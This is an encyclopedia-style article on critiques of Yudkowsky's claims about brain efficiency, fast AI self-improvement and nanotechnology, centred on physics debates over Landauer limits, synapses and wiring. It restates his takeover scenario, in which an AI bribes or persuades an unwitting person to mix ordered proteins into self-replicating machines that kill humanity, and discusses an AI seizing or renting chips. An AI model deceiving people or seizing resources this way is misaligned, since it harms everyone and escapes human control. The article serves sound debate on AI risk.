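# Critiques of Yudkowsky's claims about superintelligence, brain efficiency and nanotechnology

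## What Yudkowsky claims and what his critics dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first AI far more capable than humans to kill everyone on Earth. Besides arguing about what goals such an AI would have, he has made claims about physics and engineering. He holds that the human brain is an inefficient computer, that an AI could improve itself very quickly, and that it could then build molecular machines that people could not defend against.

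Two critics with technical backgrounds disputed these claims in 2023. Jacob Cannell argued in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that brains and living cells already work close to the relevant physical limits, which would leave a self-improving AI little to gain. He posted the essay in April on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. In September, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2023) argued in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the machines in Yudkowsky's best-known scenario depend on a line of research that stalled at its first step.

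Both sides use orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work. A fast takeoff, or "foom" in forum slang, is a rise from roughly human-level AI (often called "AGI", for artificial general intelligence) to superintelligence within hours, days or weeks, driven by the AI's improvements to itself.

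### The wasteful brain

Yudkowsky made his claim about the brain in late 2021, in a long essay of invented conversations that argues against forecasting the arrival of AI from biological quantities. In the first conversation, set in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimates that the brain performs about ten trillion operations per second, projects that supercomputers will match it by about 2010, and expects human-level AI around then. Yudkowsky's character replies that the computing power an AI needs depends on how much its builders know about minds, so a graph of hardware progress cannot show when AI will arrive. He adds that builders who really understood minds could make one as powerful as a human's with fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

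He is very confident of this and gives several reasons. One is that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not true in general, so some tasks that take a brain a lot of resources should take a chip few. Similarly, precise components can imitate noisy ones more efficiently than the reverse.

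Another reason is that biology, in his view, is not very efficient, especially at complicated functions that evolved recently. ATP synthase, the protein that makes the cell's fuel, may come close to perfect thermodynamic efficiency, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Neurons must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again. As a result, Yudkowsky wrote, the brain computes roughly half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit at body temperature allows. Readers on both sides have mostly taken that limit to be the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released when a computer erases one bit. Half a million is 5.7 orders of magnitude, which Cannell rounds to six.

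The half-million figure plays a different role in the essay than it came to play later. It measures energy, while the essay's conclusion is about how many operations a mind requires, and using less energy per operation would not reduce that number. Yudkowsky connects the two by arguing that evolution has had far longer to refine neurons than general intelligence, so if even neurons waste this much, the software running on them probably wastes a great deal too. He puts that software below 1% of the theoretical maximum. The figure is therefore one of several supports for a claim about AI forecasts, and the point about serial speed does not depend on it. It is also the easiest claim in the passage to check, which partly explains why critics seized on it.

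### Rapid self-improvement

Yudkowsky makes the claim about speed in much of his work. The most discussed version is in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster that he posted on LessWrong in June 2022. Its first point is that AI is not limited by human ability or the human pace of learning. His example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He grants that there are theoretical limits on how much a mind can learn from a given amount of evidence, since a bit of new information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks those limits are very high. He concludes only that events will not by default unfold slowly enough for people to react easily.

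That falls short of a forecast of days or hours. In an earlier paper on self-improvement, he had left open how long the process would take, anywhere from seconds to years. He pictured the AI starting with better algorithms on computers it already had or could rent, because building new chip factories would take too long.

Not every route to disaster in *AGI Ruin* passes through self-improvement. Its third point lists several kinds of system that would be dangerous enough for a first mistake to be fatal. One could build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked, and another could improve itself until it was able to do one of the other things on the list. The list also includes a system that can design molecular machines because its makers asked it to, and a system that can treat people as machinery to manipulate. Yudkowsky joins these cases with "or", so fast self-improvement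 is a premise of only some of his scenarios. He plainly expects something of the kind, though, and it makes his picture more alarming and shortens the time for a response.

### The takeover scenario

The second point of *AGI Ruin* is a general claim with an illustration attached. The general claim is that a sufficiently capable mind with any reasonable channel to the outside world would have little trouble acquiring overwhelming power that no longer depended on human infrastructure. The illustration goes as follows:

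1. The AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order.
2. It bribes or persuades someone, who has no idea that the customer is an AI, to mix the proteins in a beaker.
3. The proteins assemble themselves into a first-stage "nanofactory", a workshop of molecular size, which builds the more capable machinery.
4. That machinery makes "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines of some very stiff material that copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air.
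5. The machines ride the jet stream around the world, perhaps after joining up into miniature rockets or jets, enter people's bloodstreams, hide there and strike on a timer.

Yudkowsky imagines everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". That timing describes only the final strike, and he gives no figure for how long the steps before it would take.

The scenario was about ten years old when the critics addressed it. In an earlier version, the ordered proteins formed an artificial ribosome (the cell's protein-making machine) that took instructions from sound waves. It built a second stage of nanotechnology, which built a third, which built the diamondoid machines. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" is more recent, and titotal traced its first appearance to a Twitter post by Yudkowsky on 15 September 2021. The hope for molecular nanotechnology, machines that build objects by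 placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions, goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler. Yudkowsky shared that hope by 1999, when he guessed that the technology would arrive no later than 2010.

Yudkowsky calls his nanotechnology scenario a "lower-bound model" of how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone. He means that a superintelligence could do at least this and would probably find something better, much as a strong chess player will beat a novice with moves the novice cannot predict. On that reading, showing that diamondoid machines would not work removes one example but does not refute the general claim. But the scenario can only serve as a lower bound if it is physically attainable. Yudkowsky says he chose nanotechnology because there has been "pretty detailed analysis" of what is physically attainable, and that what this analysis supports is enough to make his point. Chemists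 and physicists may fairly question whether that is true, since it is a claim about chemistry and engineering.

Nanotechnology also serves as a measure of difficulty elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*. The ability to build a "nanosystem" marks the level at which an AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky's example of a task large enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal AI is using nanomachines to find and destroy the world's AI chips. And when he argues that an AI must be able to work far outside its training, he observes that nobody could tolerate a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology. Another very hard task would serve in most of these places, so the argument could drop the diamondoid machines and keep the same structure, but it would lose its only worked-out account of how an AI in a data centre could kill people.

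### The critics and their target

Cannell describes his background as long study of neuroscience, deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) and programming for GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI runs. He also runs a marketplace for rented GPU time. His post is blunt. He finds Yudkowsky's model "brazenly naively overconfident", and he reconstructs it as four background assumptions:

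- The brain is inefficient hardware, in energy above all.
- The brain's software is inefficient too, a tangle of special-purpose mechanisms that evolution patched together.
- There is enormous room for better software and hardware, the latter especially through Drexler's kind of nanotechnology.
- The space of possible minds is vast and human minds occupy a tiny corner of it, so a new AI would almost certainly be alien.

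In the predicted disaster, a team builds a human-level AI, which rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient, develops nanotechnology and kills all humans "within a matter of days or even hours". Cannell thinks each assumption behind this scenario is mostly wrong. He argues that if the brain's hardware and software are already good, an AI has little room to improve on them. He also argues that if AI minds turn out not to be alien, disaster is not the default outcome, however capable they become. This last point concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, which is a separate subject from the physical limits of brains and machines.

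Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this reconstruction in the comments, saying that Yudkowsky does not make these assumptions. He wrote that more efficient hardware is one of many possible ways to get AIs much smarter than people, along with huge data centres and faster clock speeds. Cannell answered that he was attacking one specific model, the fast takeoff that ends in nanotechnology, and needed only to refute its weakest steps.

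Yudkowsky's own texts partly support each of them. The 2021 essay states the first assumption nearly word for word, and the earlier paper on self-improvement describes an AI with nanotechnology quickly reaching vast new computing resources, much as Cannell says. But it was Cannell who combined these claims into a single argument that leads step by step from an inefficient brain to human extinction within days. Refuting the weakest step defeats that argument, but does much less against the list in *AGI Ruin*, which is a set of alternatives.

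The other critic, titotal, wrote a narrower post about what "diamondoid bacteria" could be, how far research towards them got and what stands in the way. A computational physicist who works on nanometre-scale simulations, titotal disclaimed specific expertise in building molecular machines and put questions about the experimental side to Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had tried some of the relevant experiments. In the discussion that followed, titotal said that the post was meant only to examine one method Yudkowsky had proposed, not to debunk AI risk as a whole.

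Cannell also takes the danger seriously. His post ends with a section on the remaining risk, where he says that AGI is a threat. In the comments he agreed that AI is "the dominant risk" and put his probability of doom at perhaps 5% to 10%, compared with the more than 50% he attributed to Yudkowsky, though he conceded that the gap might not make much difference to policy. One reader complained, with some justice, that the opening of the post gives no hint of this. Cannell also thinks it obvious that AIs will become much smarter than humans, mainly by running faster on much more power. If they do end humanity, he expects it to happen through slow economic competition, in which people eventually can no longer afford what they need to live. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that machines will pull ahead, but disagree about how quickly they could do so and by what physical means.

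### The claims in the 2025 book

In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book and its online supplement keep all three claims but change the emphasis. The first claim now covers living things in general. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the supplement, describes organisms as "nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength". On the second claim, Huntington's (2026) review of the book summarises the expected path as people using AI to develop more advanced AI. The book also adds an argument based on how fast machines could think.

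The third claim has changed most. The supplement starts from algae, which are solar-powered factories a micron wide that can double their numbers in less than a day, and from their ribosomes, which assemble almost any protein on instruction. It now treats what biology already does as the lower bound, and stronger materials as a likely improvement. This version is easier to defend because algae exist. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a superintelligence to go well beyond algae. They accept that it would need time for physical experiments, but doubt that the delay would hinder it much.

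## How close the brain comes to the physical limits of computing

The limit in dispute comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that a computer must release heat when it erases information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of the machine into one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the machine must heat its surroundings, which increases the number of states available there. The minimum heat per bit, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and kT is roughly the energy of one random thermal jostle. At body temperature the limit is about 0.0185 electronvolts (eV), where an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Physicists first measured so little heat in 2012, when they trapped a tiny bead in a double well of laser light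 and tracked it as it flipped from one well to the other, as Johnston (2012) reported in *Wiping data will cost you energy*.

The limit applies to erasing information, and a computation need not erase much. According to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, a paper on the thermodynamics of computation, Charles Bennett began studying in 1973 how algorithms could use less energy by making more of their steps reversible. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and it recovers the energy in its signals. Brains and ordinary chips are irreversible and discard information at every step, along with the energy that held it.

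Throwing away the old signal wastes energy, but it also removes the noise in that signal. Cannell argues that a reversible machine would accumulate errors, would have to spend energy to clear them, and would probably need to be large, slow or very cold. In 2023 he described the whole field as roughly one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Frank has since joined Vaire Computing, a start-up trying to commercialise reversible chips.

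Before Cannell attacked Yudkowsky's views on doom, he made his case about the brain in a long LessWrong essay. He estimates the least energy that a bit, a synapse and a length of wiring can use, and compares the total with the roughly 10 watts he says the brain uses. He concludes that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size.

### The energy of a reliable bit

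Cannell thinks Landauer's figure is far too low for a working machine, because heat can flip bits. If an energy barrier E protects a bit, the chance of an error is about e^(−E/kT). At room temperature, the error rate is nearly half at 0.02 eV, about 2% at 0.1 eV, and about one in 10¹⁷ at 1 eV. (Cannell puts the last figure at one in 10²⁵, which by his own formula would take about 1.5 eV.) He therefore estimates that a signal needs 0.1 eV if it can tolerate errors and 1 eV if it must be reliable, or roughly 5 to 50 times the Landauer limit.

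A pseudonymous LessWrong writer, DaemonicSigil, replied that this formula gives the energy needed to hold a bit, not the energy that must turn into heat. A machine can raise a barrier to protect a bit and get most of the energy back when it lowers the barrier. Only kT ln 2 has to be lost. DaemonicSigil pointed out that the Frank paper Cannell had cited for the formula explains this in the next section. Cannell answered that Frank was discussing hypothetical reversible machines in that section, and that a conventional computer loses the whole amount every time.

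DaemonicSigil then worked through the mathematics in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023) and concluded that around kT of energy is enough to erase a bit very reliably. Cannell objected that the calculation averaged over many erasures and so did not apply to erasing a particular bit at a particular moment. DaemonicSigil replied that only the energy was an average, and that each erasure would have about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of failing. Cannell then argued that lowering an energy barrier of 40 kT just creates another bit, which the machine must either keep track of or spend 40 kT to erase.

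DaemonicSigil's position is stronger on the physics. A barrier that rises and falls on a fixed schedule holds no unknown information that would need to be erased, and a machine that works slowly enough can approach the Landauer limit without losing reliability. But neither neurons nor ordinary chips recover their energy in this way, so Cannell's 0.1 to 1 eV is a fair estimate for the machines he has in mind, though it does not apply to every machine.

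### What a synapse computes

A synapse is the junction where one neuron's signal reaches another. Cannell compares what it does when a spike arrives to one step in an artificial neural network: it reads a stored weight, multiplies the signal by it, adds the result to the receiving cell's total and may adjust the weight. The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and on average each handles a spike about every two seconds. That makes about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, or up to 10¹⁵ if each counts as several multiplications.

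The energy needed depends on how precise the multiplication is. An analog device represents a number by the quantity of particles, such as ions, that carry the signal. Random variation in that quantity grows with its square root, so N particles can represent only about √N distinct levels. Eight bits of precision means 256 levels, which requires 256², or 65,536, particles. Cannell rounds this to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, one operation uses about 6,000 eV, and the whole brain's synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt. He is encouraged by a published estimate that about 100,000 ions cross the receiving membrane when a typical synapse fires.

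The floor depends heavily on the figure of eight bits. Cannell bases it partly on machine learning, where networks seem to need five to eight bits per weight to learn, but the measurements he cites from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, average about five. Five bits would need only 1,024 particles, which lowers the floor by a factor of 64. He defends the higher figure by arguing that synapses vary widely, and that the more precise ones dominate the average because the number of particles needed rises so steeply with precision.

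DaemonicSigil asked why the multiplication should be analog at all. At worst, a digital multiplier erases both of its eight-bit inputs, which is 16 bits at 0.02 eV each, or 0.32 eV in total. Cannell called the figure nonsense because it leaves out the energy that a conventional machine loses in the multiplier's own circuitry, about 10,000 transistors and 100,000 short segments of wire. By his count, a digital multiplication uses more energy than an analog one. The 0.32 eV covers only the erasure of the inputs, so a machine could get near it only if nearly all its internal steps were reversible.

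Yudkowsky made a blunter objection in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel launched in 2023. He wrote that a synapse releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules to transmit one spike and later takes them back up, in addition to the ion pumping he had described in 2021. Each of these events is irreversible. He could not see how such a process could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the thermodynamic optimum, and said he had skimmed Cannell's essay without finding an answer.

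Cannell answered that a synapse does a lot of computation, and that an analog multiplier needs many particles to make its signal distinguishable from noise. Yudkowsky replied that this did not explain why the computation required a "10,000-fold redundancy" of molecules and ions. spxtr, a pseudonymous physicist who works in nanoelectronics, later collected his comments as evidence that Cannell kept missing the point.

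That is a little unfair to Cannell, because the square-root rule does explain why a device that represents a number as a count of particles needs so many of them. But it does not explain why the best possible device, which Yudkowsky was asking about, would work that way when eight reliable switches can hold the same number. When Yudkowsky pressed the point, Cannell retreated somewhat, writing that he was not certain synapses are almost as efficient as physics allows, and that he mainly believed them to be a reasonable compromise between energy, size and speed.

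Another commenter in the contest thread accepted the numbers for the sake of argument but disputed that they measure useful computing. A chip that performs a million multiplications per second can multiply any million pairs of numbers in a second, but nobody can use a brain that way. The commenter compared synapses to gas in a container. Simulating the gas might take 10¹⁵ operations per second, but the gas is not performing those operations. Likewise, the number of operations it takes to imitate a synapse faithfully need not equal the amount of useful computing it does, and a different design might produce the same thoughts with far fewer operations.

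Cannell replied that how well a machine uses its operations depends on its software. A student's first neural network may waste most of a chip's capacity, but people still rate the chip by the operations it can perform. He argues separately that the brain's software is good too, mainly on the grounds that artificial networks became successful as they came to resemble brains. The reply is reasonable, but it limits what the energy calculation can prove. The calculation takes the brain's operations as given, so it cannot show how many operations a mind requires, which was the subject of Yudkowsky's 2021 essay.

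### The cost of wiring

Most of the brain's volume is wiring, as is most of a chip's, so Cannell also estimates the minimum energy needed to send bits along wires. He models a wire as a row of tiles about 1 nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron at these energies. Each tile copies the bit from its neighbour and erases the one it held before, so each uses the full energy of erasing a bit. At 0.1 to 1 eV per nanometre, sending one bit takes about 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per millimetre. Real chip wires fall in the same range. The brain has about a billion metres of axons and dendrites carrying perhaps 10 bits per second on average, which would take 0.1 to 1 watt by this estimate. Cannell excludes light signals and superconductors, which he considers too bulky or impractical for short connections.

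Steven Byrnes (2023), who has a doctorate in physics, rejected this account entirely in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. He started from the fact that moving information requires no minimum amount of energy. For example, all the data on Earth travels around the Sun every year without using any. Wires do lose energy, but textbook electronics explains how. A wire and the metal near it act as a capacitor, which a chip must charge or discharge to change the signal.

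Byrnes considered a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal crosses the wire so much faster than this that the voltage rises everywhere at once. The supposed tiles never hold different values, so no bit is copied from one to the next, no information disappears between them, and Landauer's argument does not apply. Byrnes was willing to accept that sending a bit must use some minimum energy, perhaps 20 kT, or about half an electronvolt, but this minimum would be the same however long the wire. Cannell's rule would require at least 100,000 electronvolts to send a bit along a millimetre of wire.

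The energy loss in real wires is close to Cannell's figure, which Byrnes attributed to the voltage that transistors need. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a wire could carry a readable signal at less than 1 millivolt. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both. Because the loss grows with the square of the voltage, running a wire at roughly a thousand times the voltage it needs increases the loss about a million times. Byrnes's own rough estimate of the loss at transistor voltage is near Cannell's number. He considered the agreement a coincidence, made more likely because both calculations combine similar physical quantities.

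Engineers have proposed several ways around the mismatch, including microscopic voltage converters next to each transistor and tiny mechanical switches. Byrnes thinks some of them are sound in principle but does not expect chip factories to adopt them soon.

The most concrete test came from spxtr in the contest thread, after another participant, Ege Erdil, suggested working out the losses of a real cable. spxtr considered a 1-watt, 5-gigahertz signal sent through 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. About nine-tenths of the power turns to heat along the way. The rest is so far above the thermal noise that, by Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times below Cannell's floor of 10.

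Cannell replied that he had never meant the floor to cover every kind of cable, that coaxial cable is as bulky as optical equipment, and that actual devices use 1 to 5 femtojoules. spxtr pointed out that those last figures include the powered electronics at each end. The cable does refute a universal minimum energy per nanometre, but it is far too thick for a chip or a brain, so it cannot show how little energy a nanometre-wide wire could use. Byrnes's analysis is better evidence on that question, and it relies only on the ordinary behaviour of a conductor.

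In a comment on Byrnes's post, Cannell regretted having called the wire energy "fundamental" and described it instead as a trade-off between space and energy. He still found it telling that evolution and human engineers had arrived at similar wire energies with such different materials. Another commenter checked the engineering papers from which Cannell had taken the tiles. In those papers, the equal energy per tile is a simplification for a chip packed as tightly as possible, in which each switch passes its output to about four neighbours. For long wires, the same papers use the capacitor formula, as Byrnes does.

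Cannell's model of a wire as a row of tiles fits nerve fibres better than metal, because an axon carries its signal through a chain of ion flows, each of which triggers the next. His wiring estimate may therefore be a decent account of the energy axons need, but it does not limit a designer who can use metal.

### Why the answers differ so much

A short calculation, which neither side published in this form, shows where the disagreement comes from. If the brain uses 10 watts to perform 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, each operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 620,000 eV. The table compares this with the two floors for an eight-bit multiplication, then does the same for 10¹⁵ operations per second.

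| Synaptic operations per second | Energy used per operation | Compared with Cannell's analog floor (about 6,000 eV) | Compared with DaemonicSigil's digital floor (0.32 eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 620,000 eV | 100 times higher | 2 million times higher |
| 10¹⁵ | 62,000 eV | 10 times higher | 200,000 times higher |

The result depends much more on the choice of floor, which changes it by a factor of about 20,000, than on uncertainty about the number of operations, which changes it by a factor of ten. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million lies between the two digital results, so it is reasonable for the standard he named, the thermodynamic limit. It is thousands of times too high if the standard is irreversible machines of the kind people know how to build.

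DaemonicSigil complained that Cannell had blurred these two standards, arguing that thermodynamics has so much authority that a claim about being near its limits sounds almost like a proof, while much of Cannell's reasoning was about which devices are practical. Another commenter suggested to Cannell that by "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" he meant only near the limits unless a person or an AI makes progress on reversible computing. Cannell agreed that this was fair and that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation". His original essay included this qualification, partly in a footnote. But *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* had accused Yudkowsky of not understanding the Landauer limit, and that accusation depends on leaving the qualification out.

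### The prize contest

Gietelink Oldenziel had started the contest because he found Cannell's analysis impressive, could not check it himself and was puzzled that so few people had discussed it. He asked only about the technical claims, not their implications for AI risk, and promised to reward entries that advanced the debate, whether or not they were right. More than a hundred comments followed, some of them heated. spxtr eventually called Cannell's model a "crackpot theory" and stopped arguing with him.

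In July 2023, the prize went to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Erdil, who received $150 each. Cannell put up part of the money. The first three had argued against him, and the organiser praised Erdil for getting both sides to say exactly where they disagreed. A self-described layman picked the winners for the substance they added, so the awards do not show who was right. But Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, was "much more skeptical" of it by the end of the debate. He thought the tile model of wires was probably invalid, though he still valued Cannell's account of the trade-offs that brains and chips both face.

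## Whether an efficient brain rules out a fast takeoff

Suppose Cannell is right that the brain is about as good a 10-watt computer as anyone could build from conventional parts. He thinks a fast takeoff then becomes unlikely, and he gave his fullest reasons in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), a partial rewrite of his first attack. There he defines foom as a jump from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation in days or hours. His argument comes down to four premises:

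1. Such a jump requires a gain of many orders of magnitude in some combination of three things: the chips and energy an AI controls, the computing it gets from them, and the intelligence it gets from that computing.
2. An AI could not acquire that much more hardware in days, because chips take months or years to make and the world has few to seize or rent.
3. An AI could not make its hardware that much more efficient in days, because brains and chips are near their limits and nanotechnology offers no way around them.
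4. An AI could not improve its software that much either, because intelligence comes from brain-like learning and a great deal of training, and evolution and AI researchers have already found the main methods.

Cannell's energy calculations directly support only the premise about hardware efficiency. The others need evidence of their own.

### Chips, power and the factory-sized brain

To show how little an AI could do with existing chips, Cannell estimated how long the AI would take to retrain itself. He assumed that each round of self-improvement means training a new network from scratch with ten times as much computing as the last. He guessed that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). He estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day.

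If human level takes 10²⁶ operations, the next level takes 10²⁷, which would keep every suitable chip on Earth busy for about ten days. If human level takes only 10²⁴, Cannell's figures imply that an AI could climb two levels in a week and get a little more than halfway through the third, though he thought it might climb all three. The AI would also have to get the chips. Cannell estimated that only about a tenth were available to rent, and that renting all of them would cost about $20 million a day.

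Habryka answered the first version of the argument, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, by saying that a superintelligence would just make a brain the size of a factory. Humanity uses very little of its energy to run brains, so an AI could use far more than a brain does without being more efficient. Cannell told him to show his calculations, and gave some of his own. A one-gigawatt power plant could run about a million GPUs, but Nvidia, the main manufacturer, was making fewer than 100,000 of its best business GPUs a year, and the data centre would probably cost over $100 billion. He doubted that even 100,000 copies of the AI such a data centre produced could disempower humanity.

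A data centre of nearly that size now exists. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that Colossus 2, the largest in operation, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Habryka was right that energy would not prevent building on this scale. But reaching it took more than three years, which supports Cannell's point about days.

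Byrnes wrote in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* that even if an AI needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or about 20 kilowatts, its electricity would cost less than his local minimum wage. (At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $2 an hour.) He expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them.

Cannell largely agreed. He noted that the world generates less than 5 terawatts, which would run 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each, and that GPU production was by far the tighter limit. In the earlier thread, he had said that energy is not an especially tight constraint on early AGI, only on superintelligence.

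That concession makes the brain's efficiency much less relevant to the speed of takeoff. If chips are scarcer than electricity, an early AI has to wait for chip factories, and would wait just as long if the brain were a million times less efficient.

Cannell argued that superintelligence needs impossible amounts of power. To estimate the power, he assumed that matching one human brain takes 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and that an AI able to kill humanity needs the brainpower of 10 billion people. One critic thought the brainpower of 10 million people would be more than enough. The table shows both versions and a third in which better software lets the AI do the same work with a hundredth of the computing.

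| Brain-equivalents needed | Software | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | As Cannell assumes | 100 billion | 100 terawatts |
| 10 million | As Cannell assumes | 100 million | 100 gigawatts |
| 10 million | 100 times more efficient | 1 million | 1 gigawatt |

According to Cannell's figure, a hundred terawatts is at least 20 times what the world generates. A hundred gigawatts would take about a hundred data centres like Colossus 2, which is an enormous but not absurd project.

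Cannell defended his figure of 10 billion brain-equivalents as the intellectual work needed to invent a much better kind of computing hardware, which he compared to all the work behind today's chip industry. He granted that taking over the world would probably require less. His critics replied that most people spend their days stacking shelves, driving or relaxing, and contribute nothing to chip design. Byrnes thought a few thousand brain-equivalents might be enough, since Hitler and Stalin each took over a noticeable part of humanity with one brain. However, each also had millions of people working for him. The estimates differ by six orders of magnitude, and nobody in the exchange had a good way to choose among them.

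### Whether better software is available

A hundredfold gain in software would bring the critic's 10 million brain-equivalents within reach of a single existing data centre, so Cannell's case against a fast takeoff depends heavily on his claim that no such gain is available. His main evidence is that evolution, over hundreds of millions of years, produced similar nervous systems in distant lineages, and that AI researchers then arrived at much the same design, large neural networks that learn by gradually improving their predictions. On this view, a dramatically better method would have to lie in an isolated region of possible designs that neither evolution nor AI research has reached.

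He also draws an analogy to video games, where programmers learned to exploit each new generation of hardware within a few years, but no engineer, however clever, will get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari. In a footnote, he says he has found possible improvements of "perhaps a few OOM" (orders of magnitude), but he thinks AI builders will need much of that just to reach powerful AGI.

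The convergence is real, but it concerns the general kind of method. Two neural networks can differ greatly in how much computing they need to reach the same performance, and evolution never selected minds for how efficiently they run on GPUs. Cannell acknowledged in the comments that his software argument was softer and less quantitative than his hardware argument, and he based it on his record of predicting that scaled-up neural networks would succeed.

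Several critics thought the energy limits were irrelevant because Yudkowsky expects an AI to begin with better algorithms on the computers it already has. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell's original essay on the brain, said that Cannell pictures hardware matching the brain first, and then self-improvement if chips can still get better. The commenter expected brain-like capability to come first from algorithms. Cannell answered such critics that even in Yudkowsky's account, changes to the code eventually reach a limit, after which the AI needs new hardware. Another critic replied that a takeoff needs only one workable route, so Cannell has to rule out all of them.

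He did try to address Yudkowsky's favourite example, AlphaZero. He wrote that the program trained on 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any human expert does in a lifetime. He also argued that Go is simple enough for a small, fast network to master, whereas the real world favours larger networks. In *Brain Efficiency* he had written that AlphaZero reached champion level in about 40,000 games, as many as a professional plays in a career, but that figure rests on an arithmetic error. He multiplied 100,000 updates by 4,000 positions and got 4 million instead of 400 million. The correct total is equivalent to about 4 million games. The correction supports his later view that AI has no advantage in learning from limited data, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's point that AlphaZero needed only about a day.

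Other readers asked why Cannell's reasoning would not also have ruled out humans. A chimpanzee's brain presumably works about as close to the physical limits as ours, yet only humans have built power stations. Cannell replied that the human brain is a standard primate brain with roughly ten times the training, about three times from its size and three times from a longer childhood. Language then allowed each generation to learn from all earlier ones, and he thinks such a change happens only once. His critics pointed to later leaps such as writing and science, and to the ability to copy a whole trained mind, which would preserve skills that people cannot put into words. With his reply, Cannell concedes that capability can rise enormously while physical efficiency stays the same. But the human rise took many thousands of years, so it is poor evidence for a takeoff in days.

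The most awkward passage for Cannell is in his own essay, where he wrote that if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train about 1,000 brain-like AIs on roughly 1,000 GPUs, in perhaps a month, for about $1 million. An efficient brain leaves little room to improve on the brain's hardware, but it also means that an AI with equally good software would need very little computing power.

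Byrnes has since built a forecast on a similar idea. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that today's language models lack a fairly simple learning algorithm that the human cortex has. Once researchers find it, he expects a single gaming GPU to be enough to train and run a human-level AI. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take up to 30 person-years of research and anywhere from almost no time to two years. His forecast doesn't require the AI to improve itself. Cannell and Byrnes agree that the cortex is a general-purpose learning system, but they reach opposite conclusions about takeoff because they disagree about how much of its method AI researchers have already copied.

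Byrnes calls the single GPU a guess and does not defend it in the essay. He compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not found despite a $1 million prize. He argues that a proof can take a lot of work to find and still look simple in hindsight. His strongest evidence is the cortex, which he takes as proof that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered.

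Some of Cannell's readers expected an intermediate outcome, in which people and AI researchers together gain about two orders of magnitude in 6 to 12 months, mostly by adjusting and combining existing networks instead of training each one from scratch. Cannell mostly agreed with the first part of this description but thought large training runs would remain important. If the readers are right that most gains won't require training from scratch, his ten-day bound does not apply.

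### Speed and heat

An AI could also pull ahead by thinking faster. Cannell expects this, but thinks heat limits the speedup. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. *Brain Efficiency* explains this slowness as a way to save energy, because power rises in proportion to speed. A machine that matched the brain's 10 watts at a thousand steps per second would need 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. If the fastest version were packed into a brain-sized space, it would be far hotter than the surface of the sun.

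The temperatures come from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, applied to an object that loses heat only by radiating it. One critic objected that brains and chips lose heat mainly by conduction to something cooler, such as blood or a metal heatsink, so the law is a poor guide to how hot they get. An engineer could even use liquid nitrogen. Cannell replied that he meant the formula only as a starting point, for a device without active cooling, and that the section was not central to his case. He maintained that a smaller brain would be harder to cool, because the same heat would have to leave through less surface. That may help explain the brain's size, but a data centre can be much larger than a brain.

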